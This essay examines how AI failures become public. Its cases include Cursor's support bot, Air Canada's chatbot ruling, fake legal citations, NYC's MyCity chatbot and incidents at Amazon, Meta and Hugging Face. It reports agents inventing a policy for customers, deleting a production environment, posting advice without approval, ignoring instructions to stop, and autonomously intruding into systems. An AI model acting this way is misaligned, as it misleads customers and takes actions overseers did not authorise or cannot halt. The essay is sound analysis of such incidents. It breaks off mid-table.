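Customers could have suspected that Sam was a bot. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare start-up, told Goldman that Cursor's support had sent her the same canned, "likely AI-generated" reply several times about a different problem. But such a suspicion would have been hard to prove, because Sam's email carried a human name and nothing marked it as automated. Anysphere has since begun labelling such replies. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, blamed the company for failing to tell users that Sam was a bot.

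Truell's statement is the only direct evidence that an AI wrote the email, so his motives matter. A company that sells AI tools gains little by announcing that its own AI misled customers, which makes the admission more credible. But customers were cancelling over the policy, and blaming the bot would have been a convenient way to drop it. A sceptic might point to the forum advice and suspect that Anysphere had tried a real restriction and then backed down.

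The best evidence against that suspicion comes from customers who were complaining about something else. A deliberate limit on devices would be unlikely to start with one version of the program, open ten sessions for a single login, or lock out a second window on the same computer. In earlier threads, the company had also allowed customers to use second machines. Truell's account is probably true.

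### What would have kept it private

Any answer to this is an inference, because nobody can rerun the week with one condition changed, but some answers are better supported than others.

An answer that nobody wanted to dispute would very likely have stayed private. If Sam had told customers they could use as many machines as they liked, that would also have been wrong, but few people would have posted an angry complaint. Even an unwelcome answer often draws only a mild complaint. In the thread *Unable to login*, a customer with two devices was advised not to use both at once, took this to be a term of service, and suggested that Cursor print it in bold on the payment page. The thread closed automatically 30 days after the last reply. Warrick stopped using Cursor's agent when support failed to fix her problem, and her experience became public through an email to a reporter who was already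 writing about Sam.

The failure might have become public even if only one customer had been logged out. That customer would still have had the email and could have posted it. A rule of one device per subscription would also annoy any programmer with a desktop and a laptop, whether or not the bug had affected them. The shared bug probably made the post more convincing and brought more people to it, but the policy alone might have been enough to make the failure public.

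The lack of a common meeting place would have mattered more, because Sam's emails were one-to-one and customers needed somewhere to compare them. Programmers have unusually many such places. The press accounts start from Reddit and Hacker News rather than Cursor's own forum, which also had plenty of complaints about the same logouts. This suggests that complaints spread further on a forum that the company doesn't control and that people other than its customers read. However, the posts on the outside sites were also the ones that quoted Sam, which could explain the attention they got. Patients of a dental practice whose bot invented a cancellation fee would have no comparable forum, and most would pay the fee or argue with the receptionist.

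Anysphere could also have adopted the policy. It could have said that Sam had described the rule a little too strictly, which would have been hard to challenge because the company already advised customers to use one machine at a time. The public would have argued about an unpopular policy with no sign that an AI had failed. There is no evidence that anyone at the company considered this, and the cancellations gave it a strong reason not to. A company would be more tempted to keep a made-up rule that harmed customers only slightly and led nobody to cancel.

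Anysphere had an easier way to hide the AI's role. Truell could have apologised for a mistake by support without mentioning the bot. Customers would have received the correct answer, and most would have had no reason to ask anything else. The incident would then have looked like an ordinary error by an employee called Sam, and no database of AI failures would have included it. Of the ways the case could have stayed hidden, this one seems the most likely to occur elsewhere, because it requires very little effort and no lie about the policy.

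### DPD, January 2024

A customer of the parcel company DPD showed that its chatbot had gone wrong without help from other customers or the company. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp was trying to find a missing parcel. When the chatbot on DPD's British service could not help, he began to experiment with it. At his request, it swore and wrote a poem about how useless DPD was. He posted screenshots on X, where they spread widely. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat.

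Beauchamp knew he was talking to a chatbot, and so did everyone who saw the screenshots. Readers could tell it had failed without hearing from DPD, because no company wants its customer service to insult the company. The same post revealed the failure and showed that a chatbot was responsible. DPD's statement added an explanation and confirmed that the screenshots were genuine.

He had provoked the swearing, though, and it misled nobody. The chatbot's earlier failure to find his parcel, or to put him in touch with someone who could, was the one that caused him trouble, but a post about that alone would probably have gone unnoticed among all the other complaints about late parcels.

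Sam's email was polite, answered the question, and sounded like something a software company might decide, so it was harder to recognise as a failure than the DPD chat. The wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot was just as plausible, and the customer who relied on it took the airline to a tribunal.

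## When a dispute ends in a published ruling: Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt spent months trying to get a refund from Air Canada, and nobody outside the dispute seems to have heard about it. The failure became public only when British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, published its decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), 460 days after the chatbot gave its answer.

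### From the answer to the ruling

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel.

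Moffatt bought a full-price ticket that day and, on 16 November, another for the return flight, then applied for the refund on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails over the winter. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and on 8 February a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay, so Moffatt filed a claim. The tribunal issued its decision on 14 February 2024, just over a year after Air Canada had admitted the failure in a private email.

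### What Moffatt had to prove

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means causing someone a loss by carelessly telling them something untrue. Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, inferred it from Moffatt's complaint about having relied on the chatbot. Moffatt had to show that each of five elements was more likely than not:

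1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was a company selling a service to a consumer.
2. The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own web page, and the airline had admitted to "misleading words".
3. Air Canada was negligent in giving it. The airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that it had not explained why the web page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other.
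4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and pursued it persistently afterwards, which fitted that account.

The third finding has the least evidence to support it. A company can take care and still give a wrong answer, and the decision contains nothing about how Air Canada built or tested its chatbot. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, called this lack of information unfortunate and suggested the airline might have defended itself by describing the chatbot's training and testing. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, which is its contract with passengers, but did not file the relevant pages, so that defence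 failed too.

The ruling is strong evidence of what the chatbot told Moffatt, but it offers little evidence of why the chatbot said it, because the tribunal relied on the documents the parties chose to file and Air Canada filed very few.

### How $650.88 became $812.02

Rivers awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. An airline employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). Air Canada was best placed to know the real figure but offered none, so Rivers accepted $380. To calculate the reduced cost, he added the taxes and charges that Moffatt would have paid anyway to that fare.

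| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,630.36 |
| Price at the bereavement rate | $474.23 | $505.25 | $979.48 |
| Damages | | | $650.88 |

The total came to $812.02 after adding $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had asked for $880, assuming that $380 included the taxes.

The damages calculation contains two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour. The prices paid add up to $1,640.36, and the reduced price of the first flight should be $464.23. Without the errors, the damages would have been $670.88.

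### Why the dispute got as far as a ruling

The screenshot was probably essential. Air Canada admitted the error three days after receiving it, and the decision mentions no record of the conversation from the airline. Without the screenshot, Moffatt would have had only a recollection of the chat as evidence against a web page that said the opposite.

Bringing the claim was also cheap. The fees were $125, which the airline had to reimburse, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. An employee represented Air Canada. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $880. According to lookoutbelow, a commenter in the forum thread *AI can help you hate Air Canada more than you already do* (2024), the tribunal takes small claims of up to $5,000 and admits lawyers only with special permission.

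Moffatt could have let the matter drop. Air Canada told the tribunal that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt denied accepting it, and the airline provided no evidence otherwise. Nothing in the decision suggests that accepting the coupon required dropping the complaint, so doing so might only have reduced the award. But a customer who has accepted a $200 coupon has less reason to spend another year pursuing the rest.

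The parties did not settle, and the decision does not explain why. Sookman, quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, asked whether the airline would have been better off settling, then added, "We don't know that Air Canada didn't try."

The last condition was that the tribunal published its reasons. A forum commenter, lookoutbelow, looked through the tribunal's other rulings on Air Canada and reported that it releases every decision, whereas the province's ordinary small claims court had no reported decisions against the airline. This is only one user's search, but if it is right, Moffatt could have won in the ordinary court with the same screenshot without producing a published ruling for a reporter to find.

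### How the ruling reached the press

The tribunal was the first to make the case public. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* notes that the decision was "posted online Wednesday", the day Rivers issued it. Both that article and Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* (2024), published on 15 February, tell the story from the text of the decision. Daily Hive also asked the airline for comment, and a spokesperson replied that it would comply with the decision and considered the matter closed. Neither article contains an interview with Moffatt.

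Legal commentary soon followed. On 16 February, the trade publication Law360 Canada ran *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation* (Khan, 2024), which summarised Rivers's reasoning. Sookman's commentary dates from the same day. By 19 February, a mailing list for legal academics was "going full tilt" on the case, according to Hedley (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Business Law Today dates the Washington Post's report to 18 February and the BBC's to 23 February.

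This sequence suggests that a reporter found the decision on the tribunal's website, though a private tip is possible. None of these accounts credits Moffatt or a law firm with drawing attention to it, and the legal commentary came after the first news reports. Moffatt's claim led to the disclosure, but as far as the coverage shows, Moffatt never addressed the public.

#### What the coverage added

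Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers interpreted this as suggesting, "in effect", that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many retellings dropped the words "in effect". Business Law Today, for instance, reported that the airline "endeavored to argue" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. One commenter in the forum thread found the argument so plainly wrong in law that they wondered whether Rivers had summarised it accurately.

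Reporters and databases also described the chatbot as AI, which the tribunal had not established. The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) calls it "AI-powered", but *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that an outdated script could also explain the error. An Air Canada spokesperson later told National Magazine that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available".

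National Magazine concluded that the chatbot was not AI-driven, and Sookman added an update saying so. The spokesperson's statement doesn't rule out all AI, because older chatbots could also use machine learning to match a question with a prepared answer. But the statement makes a language model unlikely, and so does the date, since OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after Moffatt's conversation. The case shows how an automated agent's failure can become public, but it is poor evidence of how often language models mislead customers.

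The databases also give different dates for the case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* uses the date of the chatbot's answer, 11 November 2022, and lists six press reports but not the decision. The OECD's monitor files the case under 15 February 2024, when the news broke. A researcher who used the monitor's date as the date of the failure would miss the delay of about 15 months between the chatbot's answer and the news.

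### How disputes stay out of view

McMillan advised companies in disputes over chatbots to "strongly consider settling out of court", because a claim worth only $812.02 had already made international news. This is reasonable advice for a company, but if companies follow it, the next customer with strong screenshot evidence is more likely to be paid and less likely to get a published ruling.

The earlier a settlement happens, the more it hides. If the company pays before the customer files a claim, there may be no public record. If it pays after, the complaint usually stays on the court's record, but no judge decides whether it was true. Lawsuits in the United States normally end in settlement. *What Is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers, 2009) estimated that about two-thirds of the civil cases it studied in two federal districts settled.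 That figure excludes disputes that ended before anyone sued.

Under a confidentiality clause, the customer also promises not to talk about the dispute. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 stops companies from banning customer reviews in their standard terms, but it does not cover terms that the two sides actually negotiated, as they may do in a settlement. Confidentiality clauses are hard to count because a customer who has signed one normally cannot reveal what it says. Employment and supplier contracts often contain confidentiality terms too.

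Arbitration moves a dispute from a court to a private decision-maker, whose rulings are usually unpublished. Customers often agree to it when they accept a company's terms. In *The Prevalence of Consumer Arbitration Agreements by America's Top Companies* (2019), Imre Szalai found that 81 of the 100 largest American companies, counting their subsidiaries and affiliates, had used arbitration agreements with consumers.

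Arbitration is much less common in the contracts that large companies negotiate with each other. *Arbitration's Summer Soldiers* (2008), by Eisenberg, Geoffrey Miller and Emily Sherwin, found that over three-quarters of the consumer contracts in its sample required arbitration, against less than a tenth of the companies' important contracts with parties other than consumers and employees. The sample had only 26 consumer contracts and is now old, but the gap is large. A small firm that signs up for a coding agent online probably gets standard terms, so its position may be closer to a consumer's.

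An arbitration clause alone does not stop a customer from posting a screenshot. Lemkin and the Cursor customer needed no ruling to disclose the failures they experienced. Arbitration matters more for someone like Moffatt, who lost a modest amount and, as far as anyone knows, had no audience. Many clauses allow claims in small claims court, but that informs the public only if the court publishes its reasons or somebody reports the case.

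A 2025 lawsuit in the United States made an alleged chatbot failure public without a final ruling. In April the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The complaint was already public when they settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

In November, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' Amazon accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as that user. The agent was doing what its users wanted, so the dispute is about access, not a failure like the one Moffatt suffered. But the lawsuit still made a detailed account of an agent's behaviour public.

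### Invented citations in court filings

People who use AI to draft court documents sometimes end up citing cases that do not exist. Such an error starts, much as Moffatt's did, in a private exchange between one person and a chatbot. It then goes into a document that the other side has every reason to check. The opponent can look up a case in minutes and tell the judge if it does not exist.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 personal injury case in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers cited at least six non-existent rulings that ChatGPT had produced, according to Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fabricated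 opinion.

Opponents can also catch a bad correction. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI without checking the citations, and filed a new version. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants wrote to the court again.

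The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who made the same mistake, citing an invented precedent. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. An employer might have dealt with the error quietly if it had stayed in an internal document.

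Courts also give lawyers a reason to own up that companies with a faulty chatbot often lack. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a US appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, quotes the court as writing that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

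#### The current count

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in 2025 because there was little data on how common these errors were. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. In Vaquill's breakdown from 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then in the database were from the United States. Of those American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

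The quarterly number of cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and he may well be right, but the latest figures are probably incomplete. The total rose by 150 between Vaquill's count and Robert's, and at most 117 of the added cases can be from the fourth quarter. Unless Charlotin also removed or redated some entries, at least 33 were older decisions added late.

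Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court discussed the problem, usually after finding or implying that someone had relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Charlotin states that it does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. There may be no decision to count if an opponent misses a false citation or the parties settle before the judge rules on it.

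The total also depends on how cases are collected. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and told Robert that American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. The country figures, and any comparisons based on them, therefore partly reflect how easily court records can be obtained.

Attribution is uncertain too. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 321 where the AI tool was listed as "Implied" and 145 where it was "Unidentified". Judges often infer from the kind of error that AI was involved. This is reasonable when a filing cites several convincing but non-existent cases, but people also make up or garble citations without AI.

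*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a separate British list with similar limits. Of its 100 entries, 64% involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Some entries are only suspected or disputed, and Lee warns that the percentages do not show which group makes more mistakes. People without lawyers may use AI more carelessly, and law firms may catch more of their own errors before filing. Neither list records how many filings used AI, so neither can give an error rate.

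Charlotin thinks the problem is modest: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He is well placed to judge this for filings that courts have examined, but the database doesn't cover research that never leaves an office. Tools made for lawyers can also produce false answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems designed to draw on retrieved documents. Those rates came from test questions, and newer tools may do better, so the figures cannot be applied directly to today's legal work.

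Published documents outside court can attract similar scrutiny. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) described false material in a report that the consultancy KPMG had published. Outsiders could read and check that report. But if a lawyer puts an invented case in a memo for a colleague, the colleague may look it up and delete it, or trust it and advise a client to drop a good claim. The client would have no reason to suspect that an AI was involved.

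## When journalists test a system or employees pass on its record

A reporter who can use a chatbot can expose its mistakes without waiting for a wronged customer or a court ruling. If the agent is used only inside a company, the reporter needs someone there to describe what happened or share a document. Anyone can check the answers a test produces, but the test may not show that the errors hurt anybody. Leaks usually concern a real event, but outsiders can't examine the evidence, and the company can dispute what it means.

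### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions, as part of a portal called MyCity. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, tested the chatbot and published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* on 29 March 2024 with two local newsrooms, The City and Documented.

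The reporters asked about everyday matters that a landlord, restaurant owner or other employer might need to check:

| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
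| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
| Can a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |

Rosalind Black, housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot and found more errors. It told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that there was no limit on residential rents.

The chatbot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten members of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A fluke is therefore unlikely, but the test doesn't give an error rate because the reporters chose the questions. The city claimed that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers. Jonathan Soma, a professor of data journalism at Columbia University, told The Markup in an interview republished by Nieman Lab that it was "almost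 never right". Neither the city nor Soma gave supporting figures. Soma built a similar chatbot that answered some of the same landlord questions correctly, which suggests that the city chatbot's errors on those questions were avoidable.

The Markup could mark the answers because the law is public. Cursor's customers had no such answer key.

The reporters were the first to make the errors public, but others had noticed them too. Andrew Rigie, who runs an association of restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies and that he had seen some himself. Without the article, those complaints might have stayed within the industry.

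The investigation did not establish that the errors harmed anyone. The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether anybody had acted on the false information. The city said it reviewed questions to improve the answers but otherwise deleted the data within 30 days, so an investigator would soon have been unable to find the people who got bad advice. MyCity therefore belongs with the weaknesses found in tests, although businesses were using the live service.

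#### What the city did

Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems on 2 April and kept the chatbot online. He said he had given the whole story to the team and told them to fix the problems. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the city also added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. The chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

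Readers had begun testing the chatbot as well. A tenants' lawyer posted a screenshot of it saying that tenants could not withhold rent over missing repairs. The Markup asked the same question twice in the same words and got very different answers. The city may have been changing the system by then, so a dated screenshot was the only reliable record of what the chatbot had said.

The City also obtained a recording of a panel discussion from that March in which Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government."

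Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, covered the story for the Associated Press within a week, but the chatbot stayed up for almost two more years. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended".

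The city has since moved to regulate chatbots run by businesses. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that a rule proposed in October 2026 would require companies to disclose automated customer service and offer customers a person to talk to. It would also prohibit their systems from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information.

Reporters can test a company's chatbot in much the same way. A few weeks before the MyCity story, the Washington Post reported that tax preparation companies' chatbots gave poor advice. Agents that take actions are harder to test. To catch the dental practice's agent losing an appointment, a reporter would have to book one, ask to move it, and turn up on the new day.

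### Amazon's coding agent

On 20 February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI tools had been involved in at least two outages. The main one, in mid-December, was a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The AI news site The Decoder adds that Amazon had posted an internal postmortem, a written review of what went wrong.

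Amazon published a rebuttal the same day. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that someone had set up a role (a set of permissions) incorrectly, which could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to Amazon, the disruption affected one of 39 regions and only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

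Much of this is persuasive. A tired engineer or a faulty script with the same role could also have deleted the live environment, and narrower permissions would have stopped Kiro. Amazon has the logs, while its anonymous employees may have seen only part of the event. The employees may also have had reasons to blame the tool. Engineers blamed for an outage would naturally do so, and some may have resented that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October while pressing its engineers to use AI. Amazon sells AI agents to its cloud customers, so it had a commercial reason to defend Kiro.

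But as with PocketOS, access explains only how the agent could do the damage, and Amazon's post does not address why Kiro chose to delete the environment. The records that could settle the question are nearly all inside the company:

| Evidence | Would support Amazon | Would support the employees |
|---|---|---|
| The log of the Kiro session | An engineer asked for the deletion, or saw the plan and approved it | An engineer asked for a smaller fix and Kiro chose deletion without asking |
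| The history of the role's permissions | The role had far more access than anyone intended | Engineers had used the same access safely for months |
| Repeated runs of the same task in a test copy | Engineers and other tools delete the environment about as often as Kiro does | Kiro often deletes it, and engineers rarely do |
| The internal postmortem, in the version written before reporters called | It blames the permissions and finds no fault with Kiro's choice | It lists Kiro's choice as a cause |

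The peer review that Amazon added doesn't show whether an engineer or an agent was at fault, because a second person could catch a bad decision by either.

On the public evidence, the role was probably misconfigured and Kiro probably chose the deletion. Amazon and the employees mainly disagree about which of these to call the cause. A catalogue of failures should include the case and mark the AI's part in it as disputed. The evidence is better than for the Swedish television season, because Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved.

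Employees had also told the *Financial Times* about a second incident, involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer. In a post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Anyone who read only the post could have concluded that there had been no second event.

Other outlets changed the story when repeating it. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper carrying a Reuters report, said both outages happened in December, but GeekWire's account of the original says only that they happened in recent months. In *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Landymore stated as fact that the coding tool had caused both, without mentioning that Amazon disputed this.

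Customers could have noticed that Cost Explorer was down in the affected region, in mainland China, but only an insider could have revealed that an agent was involved.

### The deleted reference to AI

Within three weeks Amazon and the *Financial Times* were arguing again, this time about the company's shopping site. The site had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage on 5 March that locked shoppers out of the checkout. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an early version of a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting. The *Financial Times* had seen both versions, and the broadcaster CNBC had also obtained internal documents. A later Fortune article (2026)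 credits CNBC with reporting the deletion, so it isn't certain which outlet reported it first.

Amazon replied on 11 March, less than a week after the six-hour outage. It said only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the newspaper had already corrected some of its first claims.

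The deletion proves little, because a colleague may have checked the draft and removed a mistake, or a manager may have removed something embarrassing. The document's edit history would show who made the change and when, and perhaps include a comment explaining it. The separate review of each outage would be more useful, because it should identify the change that caused the outage and the tools the engineer used.

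Even if Amazon is right about that week, it was answering a question about "recent" incidents, so its statement does not cover the whole pattern in the draft, which went back months. It is also odd to call the cause "unrelated to AI" when an engineer had acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. In Amazon's defence, an outdated wiki can mislead people too, and the company's systems should have limited the damage from one engineer's mistake.

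Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports of 6.3 million lost orders on 5 March, but Amazon did not identify which incident involved the AI tool, so the figure does not measure harm from AI. According to the same article, Amazon temporarily tightened reviews for about 335 critical retail systems. The company denied that junior and mid-level engineers now needed senior approval for every AI-assisted change.

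Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that Amazon's reaction is revealing. Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, could not recall AWS publicly demanding a correction over a routine outage before. The unusual demand is good evidence that Amazon worries about the reputation of its AI tools, but it does little to show what caused the outages, because a wrongly accused company would also protest.

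### Meta's internal agent

In March 2026 The Information, a technology business publication, reported that an AI agent had set off a major security alert at Meta the week before. Its reporter, Jyoti Mann, had seen internal messages and an incident report.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, employees could see sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta classed this as a "SEV1", its second-highest severity level.

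Meta confirmed the incident but disputed who was to blame. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that better checks would have prevented the exposure. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company also said that no user data was misused and that it had found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

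Meta has a point, since the agent did not change anyone's permissions and a human colleague could have given the same bad advice. But posting without approval was an action, and if the agent had shown the advice only to the engineer, it could not have misled anyone on the forum. The forum thread would show how confident the answer sounded and whether anyone questioned it. The agent's log and settings would show whether it should have asked before posting. A fair description is that the agent posted wrong advice without approval and an employee trusted it too readily.

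The databases recorded this case imperfectly. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 March, although the press accounts place it the week before. The only report it lists is The Verge's article, which credits The Information with the original story. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) refers to "Meta's OpenClaw". OpenClaw is a separate open-source agent, and The Information had only compared Meta's tool to it.

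Another Meta employee had described an agent failure in February without leaking anything. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety there, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails and ignored her instructions to stop. She had been experimenting with it on her own computer. As with Lemkin and Replit, the loss was her own, so she was free to talk about it. The engineer whose agent posted on the forum did not have the same freedom, because that failure involved the employer's systems and other people's data.

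### What a leak requires

Press coverage seems to depend more on the size of the company than on the size of the harm. Nobody contacted Amazon about the December outage, yet the story spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a widely read technology news page. Meta said nobody had misused the exposed data. Editors judged both stories worth publishing because famous companies were having trouble with a technology they were also promoting. Few editors would have been interested if a regional parcel firm's agent had taken down its expense reports for 13 hours.

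Someone also has to risk talking to a reporter, with whatever protection whistleblower law provides. This is a little safer at large companies, where many people may have read the same incident report or forum thread. The *Financial Times* found four people to describe the December outage. In an office of five, the manager could probably guess who the source was.

A written record makes it much easier for a reporter to check a source's story. Amazon says it reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers, and Meta grades its incidents by severity. These good engineering habits also produce documents that employees can leak. If a business writes nothing down, a reporter may have only one person's memory of what an agent did, though several witnesses can partly make up for a missing document.

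Most small businesses meet none of these conditions. Suppose a building supplier with eight employees uses an agent to process invoices, and the agent pays some of them twice. The bookkeeper notices, gets most of the money back and changes a setting. There is no incident report, no employee has a reason to call a newspaper, and no editor would run the story. A reporter can't test the agent either, because it has no public chat window. Failures of an agent that one person runs on a home computer also stay private, unless that person posts about them.

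The dental practice is slightly more exposed, since a reporter could text its agent. Nobody is likely to investigate a single practice, but if a thousand practices used the same booking agent, a reporter could test several of them and write about the developer. Those tests would still miss mistakes in the practice's internal records, which patients never see.

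## When outsiders are affected or the developer reports itself

The building supplier's double payments would leave evidence outside the firm. Every business that its agent paid twice has a bank statement showing both payments. Those businesses never promised the supplier confidentiality, and the supplier can't delete their records.

Outsiders affected by an agent never chose to use it. Unlike employees or customers, they usually have no contract with the operator that could stop them from talking. But they may see only a strange payment, message or login, with nothing to show that an AI agent was behind it. Some also have reasons to keep quiet, such as wanting to hide their own weak security or keep an extra payment.

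Most of the 2026 cases of this kind involve agents that AI companies were training or testing, not agents in commercial use. The developer was also the operator and had often switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) covers 18 incidents from that year. Only one, a hostile blog post about a volunteer programmer, involved a deployed agent. The paper leaves out incidents known only from press coverage, so commercial agents probably account for more than one in 18 of the publicly known cases.

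### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered part of its production systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards.

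Both guesses were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, as OpenAI later set out in a technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
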